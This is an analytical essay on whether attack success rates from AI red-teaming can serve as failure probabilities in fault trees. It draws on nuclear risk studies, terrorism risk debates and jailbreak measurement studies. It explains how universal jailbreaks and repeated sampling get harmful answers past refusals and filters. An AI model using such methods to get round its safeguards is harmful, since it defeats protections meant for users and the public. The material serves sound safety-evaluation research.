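# Attack success rates as failure rates: AI safeguards under adaptive attackers and optimization pressure

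## Fault trees, failure rates and AI safeguards

Safety engineers estimate the risk of a rare accident with a fault tree, a diagram that traces the accident back to smaller failures. They give each smaller failure a probability and combine the probabilities. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems try to get a system to do something its safeguards should prevent, and they report the share of attacks that succeed, called the attack success rate. Failure probabilities and attack success rates both lie between 0 and 1 and both concern protection that fails, so it can seem natural to use an attack success rate as a failure probability in a fault tree.

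In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) include fault trees among the classical tools they would adapt to advanced AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) caution that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify the ways of failing in advance. They consider that assumption a poor fit for large language models without substantial adaptation of the method. The narrower question of whether an attack success rate can serve as a failure probability depends on what the numbers in a fault tree mean.

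### How a fault tree works

The analyst starts from one unwanted event, the top event, such as the rupture of a pressure vessel. She traces its possible causes, then the causes of those, until she reaches basic events, which need no further analysis. She assigns each basic event a probability. If the top event is too general, the tree becomes unmanageable, so an analyst studying a submarine might separate loss under hostile attack from loss in routine operation. A fault tree covers only the failures that the analyst thought of and found credible.

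Gates connect the events. An OR gate's output occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do. For two independent inputs with probabilities p and q, the output probability is p × q for an AND gate and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for an OR gate. The OR probability is close to p + q when p and q are small.

Take an invented example, a vessel with two barriers against a surge in pressure. The first barrier is an automatic shut-off, which consists of a sensor and a valve. The second is a relief valve that lets the pressure out. Suppose that in a surge the sensor sends no signal with probability 0.004, the shut-off valve sticks with probability 0.006, and the relief valve stays closed with probability 0.02. The tree then works out as follows:

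- The shut-off fails if the sensor OR its valve fails: 1 − (0.996 × 0.994) = 0.00998, or about 0.01.
- The vessel ruptures if the shut-off AND the relief valve fail: 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002.

One surge in 5,000 would rupture the vessel. If a surge comes once every ten years on average, the vessel would rupture about once in 50,000 years of operation. Even without numbers, the tree shows that no single basic event can rupture the vessel, because the relief valve and one of the other two parts must both fail.

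Using several barriers is attractive because their failure probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent. Three independent barriers that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a billion. If a technician miscalibrates two of them on the same afternoon, their failures are not independent and the multiplication no longer holds.

Engineers at Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme, as the historian Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The best-known early application is the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treated all failures of a reactor's safety systems as possible, gave them probabilities and combined these into an estimate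 of the overall risk of an accident. Critics found incomplete data and flawed calculations, and the NRC rejected part of the study in 1979, although Wellock credits the study with identifying the weaknesses behind that year's accident at Three Mile Island.

### Where the probabilities come from

Analysts quantify basic events with a failure rate or a probability of failure on demand. A failure rate, usually written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time, such as an hour. It suits a part that runs continuously, such as a motor. The probability of failure on demand is the chance, a number without units, that a protective component fails when it is needed. It suits a part that sits idle until an emergency, such as the relief valve above.

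Turning a rate into a probability takes an assumption. Suppose that a working component has the same chance, λΔt, of failing in every short interval Δt, however long it has already run. Write R(t) for the probability that it survives until time t. To survive a little longer, it must first reach t and then get through the next interval:

R(t + Δt) = R(t) × (1 − λΔt)

Subtracting R(t) from both sides, dividing by Δt and letting Δt shrink towards zero gives dR/dt = −λR. The component works at the start, so R(0) = 1, and the solution is

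R(t) = exp(−λt).

A motor with a failure rate of 0.00001 per hour that runs for a year, or 8,760 hours, survives with probability exp(−0.0876) = 0.916 and fails with probability 0.084. When λt is below about 0.1, analysts often use λt itself as the failure probability, here 0.088, which slightly overestimates the risk.

The formula assumes that a part's failure rate doesn't change with age, so a motor that has run for ten years is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Real parts often fail early because of manufacturing defects, or late because they wear out, so a plot of their failure rate against age looks like the cross-section of a bathtub. The constant rate applies to the flat bottom of that curve.

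Engineers can also derive a probability of failure on demand from a failure rate. A part on standby may break unnoticed and stay broken until the next test. If engineers test it every T hours, the chance that it is already broken rises from zero just after a test to roughly λT just before the next one, and averages λT/2. With the same λ as before and a monthly test (720 hours, a frequent interval in the NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975)), the average is 0.0036. For other parts, starting itself causes the strain, so a fixed probability p of failure per demand fits better. The chance of at least one failure over n independent demands is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

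Values for λ and p come from many similar machines, because they cannot be learned from one machine that has not yet failed. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, analysed 25 years of data on the emergency diesel generators of US commercial nuclear plants. The study counted a generator that did not start, or that started but could not take up its load, towards failures per demand. It counted one that stopped after the first hour of running towards failures per hour. Thousands of machine-hours recorded elsewhere are evidence about the next start at a particular plant because the generators are alike and the plants use them in similar ways. In the NRC appendix, a component's "pedigree" is the set of characteristics that should match: its type and manufacturer, the way it fails, its specifications and its environment.

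Even here, analysts need to check whether test results match performance in an emergency. The values that US analysts use for diesel generators include failures during test starts, but a generator might behave differently when a plant needs it without warning. Ma therefore compared the failures on unplanned demands with those values. He also found that, over the latest ten years, the probability of failing to start had fallen for the generators of the general emergency power system and risen for those that drive one cooling system, so a failure probability in a handbook can become outdated.

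The failure rate need not be precise. The NRC team accepted errors of about a factor of ten because its aim was to assess risk, and it used ranges rather than the single best values of ordinary reliability analysis. For a diesel generator that fails to start, the 1975 value was 0.03 per demand, with a range from 0.01 to 0.1. An attack success rate that is off by a factor of two or three would therefore be within the error the team accepted.

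Where experience is limited, though, estimates can differ by far more than a factor of ten. Around 1970, American experts argued about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed. Staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator at the time, estimated 1 in 1,000, allowing for causes that disable redundant parts together, such as an electrical fire. General Electric, which built reactors, estimated about 1 in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that one of the Commission's technical advisers spoke of "fake probabilities". He also notes that the staff's own informal target for any one accident scenario, 1 in 10 million, would have taken generations of operating experience to confirm.

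### Random failures and systematic faults

This arithmetic suits parts that break, but much of what goes wrong in a modern safety system has other causes. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, separates the two cases. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of its standard (IEC, 2022) describes random hardware failures as the result of degradation. Systematic failures come from causes such as a wrong specification, a forgotten requirement, a software error or a maintenance mistake.

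A software error makes a program do the wrong thing whenever a certain combination of inputs arrives. With other inputs, the program runs correctly indefinitely, since the error does not wear in or wear out. According to a note from an international technical report, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, a systematic failure occurs with a probability of 1 when its conditions are met. Any lower probability assigned to the failure describes how often those conditions arise. Every copy of the program contains the same error, so pooling records from ten thousand copies helps only if their users give them similar inputs.

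Engineers can replace a worn valve with an identical one, but to remove a systematic fault they have to change the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. This is why IEC sets requirements for every phase of a system's life, from concept and specification to later modification, alongside numerical targets for failure. It cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of cases, and more than 60% of the failures were already in the system before it went into service.

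The line between random and systematic failures is not always clear. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, posted to a mailing list of safety engineers, Morgan (2018) objected to a standard wording that ties random failures to degradation. When a stray particle flips a bit in a computer's memory, the event is physically random, but nothing has degraded. The objection is fair, and AI systems add a similar complication. Language models usually generate text partly by chance, so they may refuse a request once and grant it the next time.

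### Safeguards and the attack success rate

An AI safeguard is a measure to stop a system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Large language models, which write text in reply to a user's input, commonly have more than one. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they may add filters that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only a single request, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests to one system, so an attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request.

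To test a safeguard, testers list attack goals, which are pieces of harmful help that the system should withhold. They then attack the system, and a person or another AI model judges whether they achieved each goal. The attack success rate is the share of goals judged achieved under that test's rules and budget. The rules specify how complete a harmful answer must be to count and what the testers may know about the safeguard. The budget sets how many attempts the testers get and how long they may continue.

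Suppose a test reports an attack success rate of 2%. Can an analyst assign a probability of 0.02 to the basic event "the filter lets a harmful answer through", as in the relief valve example above, or does the rate apply only to the attacks that the testers tried?

Recording an attack success rate as a failure probability has some merit. A diesel generator's failure probability is also the share of trials that end in failure, and it also depends on how failure is defined. Since 2016, the series of studies that includes Ma's has counted only outright failures, whereas earlier editions gave partial weight to degraded generators that would probably have failed. Analysts deal with such choices by stating them. A relief valve with a failure probability of 0.02 lets through one surge in 50, which puts it in the lowest of IEC's four safety integrity levels, covering risk reductions by a factor of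 10 to 100.

A 2% attack success rate can describe two different kinds of safeguard. Suppose testers use one prompt for each of 100 attack goals. In the first case, every prompt has a 2% chance of getting through each time someone sends it. That safeguard resembles the relief valve, and the formula for repeated demands applies. In the second case, two of the prompts get through every time and the other 98 never do. That is a systematic fault, and 0.02 is only the share of the testers' prompts that trigger it. A user who knows which two prompts work will succeed every time, even though picking from the list at random would succeed only 2% of the time.

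Unlike a pressure surge acting on a valve, an attacker can search for the weak spot in a filter and pass it on. Touzet and colleagues therefore use a separate term, threat modelling, for risk modelling that accounts for an adversary who intends harm. They also point out that developers do not assemble advanced AI models from parts that people designed and can interpret one by one, so an analyst lacks the list of well-understood components from which a reactor study begins.

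Putting the filter in the relief valve's place in the small tree shows how much this matters. If the model's trained refusal fails with probability 0.01 and the filter independently fails with probability 0.02, a harmful answer gets out on 0.0002 of requests, or 1 in 5,000. For a user with a jailbreak that always defeats the same filter, the filter's failure probability is 1, so a harmful answer gets out on 1 in 100 requests even if the refusal holds up as well as before.

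## Random stress and deliberate attack

A relief valve's failure probability, like an attack success rate, depends on conditions. Corrosion makes the valve stick more often, and a computer chip fails sooner in a hot cabinet than in a cool one. An engineer could therefore argue that attack success rates can be used in fault trees if the analyst specifies the attacker, just as she specifies the temperature for a chip, and enters the matching number. Anyone who argues against using attack success rates as failure probabilities needs to answer this objection first.

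The argument runs as follows:

1. Every failure probability holds only under certain conditions.
2. To use one in a fault tree, an analyst needs to know how often those conditions will occur.
3. An attacker chooses the conditions, and does so after seeing the safeguard.
4. The share of a tester's attacks that succeed therefore doesn't tell the analyst how often later attackers will succeed, unless she also knows how they will choose.

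### How failure rates depend on conditions

The engineer is right that hardware failure rates depend on conditions, sometimes strongly. Heat speeds up many of the processes that wear out electronic parts. Engineers commonly describe the effect with the Arrhenius equation, a formula from chemistry in which the rate of a process is proportional to exp(−E/kT). Here T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin) and E is the activation energy, the energy barrier that the process has to overcome. Dividing the rate at a higher temperature T₂ by the rate at a lower temperature T₁ shows how much faster the part fails:

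exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

For an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts and a rise from 55°C to 85°C (328 to 358 kelvins), E/k is about 8,120 kelvins and 1/328 − 1/358 is 0.000255. The exponent is therefore 2.07, and e^2.07 is about 8. A chip that fails once in 10 million hours at 55°C would fail about eight times in that time at 85°C.

Engineers use this when they test parts. A chip run for 1,000 hours at 85°C wears roughly as much as one run for 8,000 hours, or eleven months, at 55°C. The conversion assumes that heat only speeds up the process that would have worn out the chip anyway. At a temperature that melts the solder, the chip fails for a different reason and the conversion no longer applies.

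A fault tree can therefore still be used when the failure rate changes eightfold. The analyst measures the temperature in the cabinet, or assumes the hottest day on record, and calculates the rate from that temperature, which doesn't rise in response to her analysis.

A program's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that engineers can still give it a failure probability, because nobody knows when an input that triggers an error will next arrive. Engineers describe the mix of inputs in actual use with an operational profile, which gives each possible input a probability. If Q(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and F is the set of inputs on which the program fails, the probability of failure is

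p = Σ Q(x), summed over all x in F.

Suppose a program rejects 29 February as a date of birth. About one person in 1,461 was born on that day, so the program fails for roughly 0.07% of the general public. In a maternity ward registering births in February of a leap year, it would fail for about one baby in 29. Only the profile differs between the two cases. Testers who draw their test dates from the public's profile can estimate p for the public, but their estimate would be too low for the ward by a factor of about 50.

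### What changes when someone chooses the conditions

An attacker who knows about the error types 29 February every time, so Q(29 February) and p are both 1. An attacker who doesn't know any member of F has to search for one, and p then depends on how well and how long they search.

Knowing how a part responds to stress is no longer enough under deliberate attack. If a saboteur could heat the cabinet, the Arrhenius equation would still give the right failure rate for each temperature, but the analyst couldn't use records of past summers to decide which temperature to put into it. The saboteur might also cut a cable instead, so the analyst couldn't be sure that temperature was the condition to worry about.

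The analyst could assume the worst and set the failure probability to 1. That is safe, but it treats a safeguard that most attackers would fail to break as if it gave no protection. She could also limit the estimate to people who do not adapt, since the argument above concerns attackers who study the safeguard and change their approach. Many users of a language model may never try to get round its safeguards, and some may copy an old jailbreak, try it once and give up. If their behaviour is steady, it has an operational profile, and a success rate measured on a sample of their requests could work much like a software failure probability.

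### Three tests for a number in a fault tree

Three tests help to decide whether a number can serve as an input to a fault tree:

- It is stable. Measuring it again under the same stated conditions gives the same result, within the expected error.
- It does not shift because somebody changed the design or published the estimate.
- The tree's gates can combine it with the other inputs. The inputs must refer to the same demands, and the analyst must know how strongly they depend on one another.

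A diesel generator's probability of failing to start does fairly well on all three. It drifts over a decade, as Ma found, but slowly enough for analysts to keep it up to date. Publishing it has no effect on the generators. Combining it with other inputs is harder, because a single cause can disable several components together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1984 *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document* listed the modelling of these common-cause failures as an area that needed improvement.

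When a design changes, the analyst has to check whether the stress on it changes in response. Pressure surges do not become more frequent or take a different form because a plant has installed a better relief valve, so the analyst can simply enter the new valve's lower failure probability.

Even with natural hazards, people can respond to a safeguard in ways that increase the damage. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) mentions this feedback in flood risk. Better flood protection doesn't change the rainfall, but it encourages people to build on the flood plain, so the next flood to get through does more damage.

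The safeguard that always lets through the same two of a tester's 100 prompts scores 2% every time the test is repeated. If the developer blocks both prompts, the rate falls to 0%. This is an improvement against users who copy prompts from the list, but an attacker who writes new prompts in response may still get through, and the 0% doesn't measure how long that would take. The gates are also a problem, because an attacker looks for a single prompt that defeats both the filter and the model's trained refusal.

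### The dispute over terrorism risk

Analysts of terrorism risk have argued over whether methods developed for accidents carry over to attackers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and Congress urged the new department to work with the national laboratories. The laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, the approach that grew out of reactor studies and relies on fault trees. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, tell this history as critics of the result. The formula at issue was

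Risk = T × V × C.

T, the threat, is the probability of an attack. V, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs. C is the consequence of a successful attack, such as the number of lives lost. Of the three, V is the most similar to an attack success rate.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. In a passage that Brown and Cox quote, they assume that "all probabilities are conditional on our current state of knowledge". They see no fundamental difference in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered systems.

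There is a good case for this view. After a month on standby, a relief valve is either stuck or not, and the analyst bases her 0.02 probability that it is stuck on what she knows about valves of that kind. An attacker may likewise have already decided where to strike. The analyst doesn't know his decision, but she can assign a probability to each possible target and revise it when new intelligence arrives.

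Two years earlier, Cox (2008) had criticised the formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* on several grounds, including its failure to adjust for correlations among its factors. In an invented example, a guard watches a warehouse every other night. On guarded nights, a burglar tries to break in with probability 0.01 and succeeds in 10% of attempts. On unguarded nights, he tries with probability 0.09 and succeeds in 90%. Averaged over all nights, T is 0.05 and V is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.025 successful burglaries per night. The true figure is higher, at (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.9)/2 = 0.041, because the burglar comes mostly when the guard is away.

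An analyst can correct this and keep the formula by using the 82% success rate among attempted burglaries, which gives 0.05 × 0.82 = 0.041. But if the owner now hires a guard for every night, the 0.01 for guarded nights may no longer hold, because it comes from a time when the burglar could wait for the next evening. He may now try guarded nights more often, bring an accomplice or move on to another warehouse, and the analyst can't tell which from the old figures.

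### Estimates that change the attack

Brown and Cox argue that estimating how likely an attack is can even make the estimate wrong. Suppose the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, based on how difficult each would be, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He carries out the third, so the two attacks that the experts considered most likely have a probability of zero.

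The opposite can happen too. An attacker who is unsure of his chances might choose whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. The ranking is then always right, but a random ranking would be too, because the attacker would follow it just the same.

A patient attacker waits until his chance of success, which varies from day to day, is at least p. Suppose the chance on any given day is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An attacker with p = 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. With p = 0.9, he waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. An impatient attacker who strikes on the first day succeeds 50% of the time. The defences are identical in all three cases, so V, the probability that an attack succeeds, has no definite value until the analyst specifies the attacker's patience.

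An attacker might also base his threshold on the defender's published estimate of V. In Brown and Cox's example, he treats that estimate as an upper limit and sets p at half of it. If the defender publishes 0.6, he attacks once his chance of success reaches 0.3. If she revises her estimate to 0.4, his threshold drops to 0.2, so any estimate she publishes is twice the value that triggers an attack.

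These decision rules are invented, and most of them depend on the attacker seeing the defender's estimates, which a government can keep secret. But the patient attacker with a fixed threshold does not need to see them, and neither does the attacker in the example the paper relies on most.

### An attacker who does his own research

An attacker can attempt plan A or plan B, but not both. Both sides initially believe A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. The attacker cares only about success. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill 1 million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting deaths at either target to 200,000.

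The standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, since 0.6 is more than 0.3, and recommends defending B heavily. But suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and carries it out. With probability 0.4 he learns that it wouldn't, and tries A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The two defences then compare as follows:

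- Defending B heavily saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average.
- Defending both lightly saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

The defender who relied on the standard analysis would lose 36,000 more lives on average, entirely because of what the attacker learns about plan B. Secrecy would not help her, because he never looks at her estimates. Her defences don't affect his choice either, since they reduce the number of deaths but not his chance of success.

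Brown and Cox grant that the standard answer is correct if the attacker learns little from his research. Suppose the research could only move his estimate for B to 0.4 or 0.8, and for A to 0.25 or 0.35. B would remain the better target whatever he found, so the defender should protect B.

When the defender does not know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. The table gives the expected deaths under each defence, calculated from their figures. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if he finds that both plans would work, and does not attack if neither would.

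| What the attacker can find out | Defend A heavily | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes his choice | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would each work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The worst result is 612,000 deaths if she defends only A, 342,000 if she defends only B and 144,000 if she defends both. Under robust optimisation she would therefore choose the light defence of both, although defending only B would halve the deaths if the attacker knew nothing useful.

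In Brown and Cox's example, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72% when the attacker can research both plans. He then attacks in 72% of cases instead of all of them, but every attack succeeds. This makes it doubtful that the defender's risk is lowest in this case, as Brown and Cox conclude because the attacker sometimes decides not to attack.

### Success rates from past attacks

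Records of real attacks might seem a better source for V than expert opinion. Brown and Cox invented a set of records to show how they could mislead. The defender sees only the first row of this table, but the attackers also know the other two:

| Attackers | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
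| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, but the defender concludes from the overall rates that she is about four times as vulnerable to type A. Type A has the higher overall rate because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If she strengthens her defences against A and the attackers switch to B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before. The overall rates correctly describe past attacks, but they combine the difficulty of each attack with the skill of the people who tried it. An attack success rate that pools skilled and unskilled testers has the same weakness.

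Ezell replied in a letter to the journal. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) reports that he called it an "obvious fact" that when intelligence analysts assess the probability of an attack, they consider what terrorists know. He also objected that toy examples do not prove the alternative methods would work at full scale.

Brown and Cox answer that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack. In the table above, an analyst could not work out the other two rows from the first. They add that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. A counterexample does refute the claim that the formula always ranks risks usefully, but it doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice. Ezell's doubt about scale also remains, since an example with two targets can't show that robust optimisation would work for thousands.

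The two sides also disagree about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasts, which they summarise as showing that experts did slightly worse than random guesses. Ezell points to a US military early-warning system for international crises, with standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox respond with an evaluation by O'Brien (2010), who found that naive models could come close to those standards by relying largely on the recent past. Such models do well while conflict or peace continues, but miss the start and end of conflicts. None of this evidence concerns attacks on particular targets, so it justifies caution about expert estimates of T but doesn't settle how good they are.

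The two-target example resolves much of the disagreement. To calculate the 576,000 lives, Brown and Cox give the attack on B a probability of 0.6. That number is conditional on what the defender knows, as Ezell and colleagues require. She knows that the attacker can investigate B and the odds of what he will find. Brown and Cox say that modelling the attacker's future information is possible, and they object to leaving it out. Ezell's principle therefore holds, but it doesn't justify asking experts for T and V and multiplying the answers.

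### The National Research Council's verdict

The National Research Council examined six of the department's models and methods. It endorsed breaking risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but rejected the product T × V × C as "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the three factors are usually not independent and feed back on one another. The council said analysts could in principle account for the dependence by estimating conditional probabilities and multiplying those, as in the warehouse example. But the feedbacks, in which a choice that affects one factor changes the others, could not "be represented so simply".

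The committee had no such objection to the department's use of the same formula for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, and judged those models to be near the state of the art. For a river, T comes from records of past flow, which often cover only 50 to 100 years, though geologists can extend them with traces of much older floods. V comes from engineering models of the levees. The uncertainty can still reach a factor of ten or more, but analysts can identify and quantify it, and they compare their predictions with actual floods. Since the committee accepted errors this large for natural hazards, imprecision was not its main reason for rejecting the calculation for deliberate attacks.

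The committee also found numbers that were far too precise. In one example with made-up data for a part of Chicago, security measures raised a regional index from 52.48 to 68.78, and officials called this a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell what had decreased by 31.06%. It added that if the index were accurate only to within 20%, the true order of the two values could be reversed.

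The Federal Emergency Management Agency, a part of DHS, left vulnerability out of its grant calculations by setting V to 1, partly because it lacked the staff to assess every applicant. In most programmes, it weighted consequences at 80% and threat at 20%. Consequences depended mostly on population, so the committee concluded that the formula came close to using population as a stand-in for risk. An analyst who sets a safeguard's failure probability to 1 should likewise expect the other terms to determine the risk estimate, which would then not reflect how well the safeguard works.

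### Models of the attacker's choice

In 2008 Cox proposed a two-level model instead. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each of her options, then chooses the option that leaves her best off after that response. In the two-target example, suppose now that the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible, can see the defences and does no research. If she defends A heavily, he attacks B and kills 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000 people on average. If she defends B heavily, he attacks A and kills 300,000. If she defends both lightly, he attacks B and kills 120,000. Defending both lightly is therefore her best choice. The model determines which target he attacks, so she doesn't need to estimate the probability of an attack on either one.

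The National Research Council recommended methods of this kind, which military planners had used for years. Some of these methods include a third step, in which operators keep the damaged network running as well as they can. Students at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown worked, had used network models in more than 100 studies of systems such as power grids, railways and water supplies.

These models also have limitations. The defender must know what the attacker wants and list the attacks open to him. The analysis omits any attack she leaves out, just as a fault tree omits unforeseen failures. If she assumes an attacker who always finds the best move, she gets an upper limit on the harm that the listed attacks could do. This helps her choose between defences, but doesn't tell her how often the top event will occur.

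Adversarial risk analysis derives the probability of an attack from a model of the attacker. Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks (2009) set out the approach in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*. The defender lists what the attacker may want, know and be able to do, gives each possibility a probability, and works out his best attack in each case. The probability of an attack on a given target is the sum of the probabilities of the cases in which he would choose it.

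Suppose the defender in the original example thinks there is a 50% chance that the attacker can find out whether an attack on B would work and a 50% chance that he can find out nothing useful. The probability of an attack on B is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. Averaging the first two rows of the table of expected deaths gives 120,000 if she defends B heavily and 132,000 if she defends both lightly, so she should now concentrate on B. Robust optimisation favoured defending both because, unlike this calculation, it does not use her belief about the attacker's research. Defending both would be better if she put the chance that his research is useless below 37.5%.

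The 0.8 is conditional on her knowledge, as Ezell and colleagues wanted, and allows for what the attacker may learn, as Brown and Cox demanded. It also depends heavily on an even split that she may have little evidence for. If her defences affect the attacker's choice, she has to recalculate the probability for every design she considers. She can use the result in a fault tree for one design and one description of the attacker, but she can't look it up in a handbook as she would a motor's failure rate.

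### Sabotage in nuclear risk studies

Nuclear engineers knew about this limit of their method early on. Norman Rasmussen, who had led the *Reactor Safety Study*, wrote in 1976 that one of the study's basic assumptions was that failures are essentially random. In the remark, quoted by the National Research Council, he said this assumption was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

Eight years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that risk assessments had not traditionally included sabotage as a cause of accidents. Regulators dealt with it separately. The risk of sabotage "has never been estimated", the Commission wrote, mainly because the frequency of the threat is hard to quantify. In the same document, the Commission suggested that estimates of how often an earthquake would melt a reactor core could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction, but still considered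 them worth making.

In January 1986, Andrews, Tabatabai and colleagues at Pacific Northwest Laboratory published *A Ranking of Sabotage/Tampering Avoidance Technology Alternatives*, which compared 25 changes to the design or operation of nuclear plants. They described their study as the first to calculate a core-melt frequency from past acts of sabotage and tampering. The study defined sabotage as an act that starts an accident, and tampering as one that disables equipment and so does harm only if an accident begins for another reason.

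They combined the Commission's records of security incidents from 1976 to 1983 with 35 years of Department of Energy records. Most of the incidents had no bearing on reactor safety. In the category that mattered most, sabotage combined with tampering, they had a single case, a suspected deliberate act at a test reactor. They gave it a weight of 0.1 because commercial plants differ from that reactor, and divided by the 575 reactor-years that US plants had operated:

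0.1 / 575 = 0.00017 per reactor-year.

This gave a core-melt frequency from sabotage of about 0.0002 per reactor-year, or once in 5,000 reactor-years, at both modelled plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had put the usual estimate for severe accidents from other causes at around once in 10,000 reactor-years. Taken at face value, these figures make sabotage the larger danger.

Andrews and colleagues called the figure highly uncertain and intended the results only for ranking the 25 changes against one another. The estimate would be zero if the incident at the test reactor was an accident, and ten times higher if it deserved a weight of 1. A longer record would reduce this uncertainty, but it would still describe people who faced the old designs. The ranking therefore also depends on the assumption that saboteurs would not respond to a change by choosing a different target.

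Fault-tree logic proved useful against sabotage even without frequencies. Andrews and colleagues drew on studies that identified which combinations of locations in a plant hold the equipment that prevents a release of radioactive material. If a release requires two separate systems to fail, a saboteur has to defeat both, so the AND gate still applies, but multiplying the two failure rates is no longer valid. The threat assessments they describe likewise covered the resources an attacker would need to cause a given level of damage, but usually not how often anyone would try.

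## What an attack success rate measures, and how it grows with attempts

Andrews and colleagues had to base their sabotage estimate on a single suspected case. People who test AI safeguards rarely lack data because they can run thousands of attacks, but it is harder to tell what their attack success rate measures.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an attack success rate with the result of a medical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, that is a fact about those patients. Doctors use it to estimate survival among everyone who might receive the treatment. In the same way, an attack success rate is a fact about the attacks in one test, and testers use it to estimate how often attacks of that kind would succeed in general. What exactly they are estimating depends on four choices:

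- the success criterion, which specifies the responses that count as harmful
- the distribution of goals, meaning the kinds of harmful help that attackers want and how often they want each
- the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can spend
- the rule for aggregating attempts, which turns the results of several attempts at one goal into a single verdict

Two teams can therefore test the same system but estimate different quantities, and a team can raise its attack success rate just by allowing more attempts at each goal.

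### One response against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examine how Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak with an older one. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model from Meta, the new jailbreak had an attack success rate of 0.89 and the older one 0.31. Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses per goal for the new jailbreak, eight under each of 49 settings of the model, and one per goal for the older jailbreak. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 responses, and the goal counted as achieved if the judge accepted that response.

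Even a weak attack looks strong with 392 responses, because if each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 98%. The new jailbreak may still be better, but these two figures don't establish that, just as comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another wouldn't show which treatment is better.

To see how much the settings themselves contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The success rate for single responses stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose under settings that made the output more random. Those settings lowered the chance of success for many prompts and raised it slightly above zero for others, which hardly changed the average. But if a prompt's chance of success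 per response rises from 0% to 3%, its chance of at least one success in 49 responses rises from 0% to 78%.

They also sent 160 prompts without any jailbreak to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat and collected 50 responses to each. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues, who had compiled the prompts, had tested 17 jailbreaks on various models with about 50 attempts per prompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, their best jailbreak reached 88%, and most others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should show that it beats repeating the unchanged prompt.

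The choice of prompts inflates some of these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 prompts, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, asked for nothing forbidden. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Part of the 0.83 may therefore come from questions that the model was right to answer.

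### Errors by the judge

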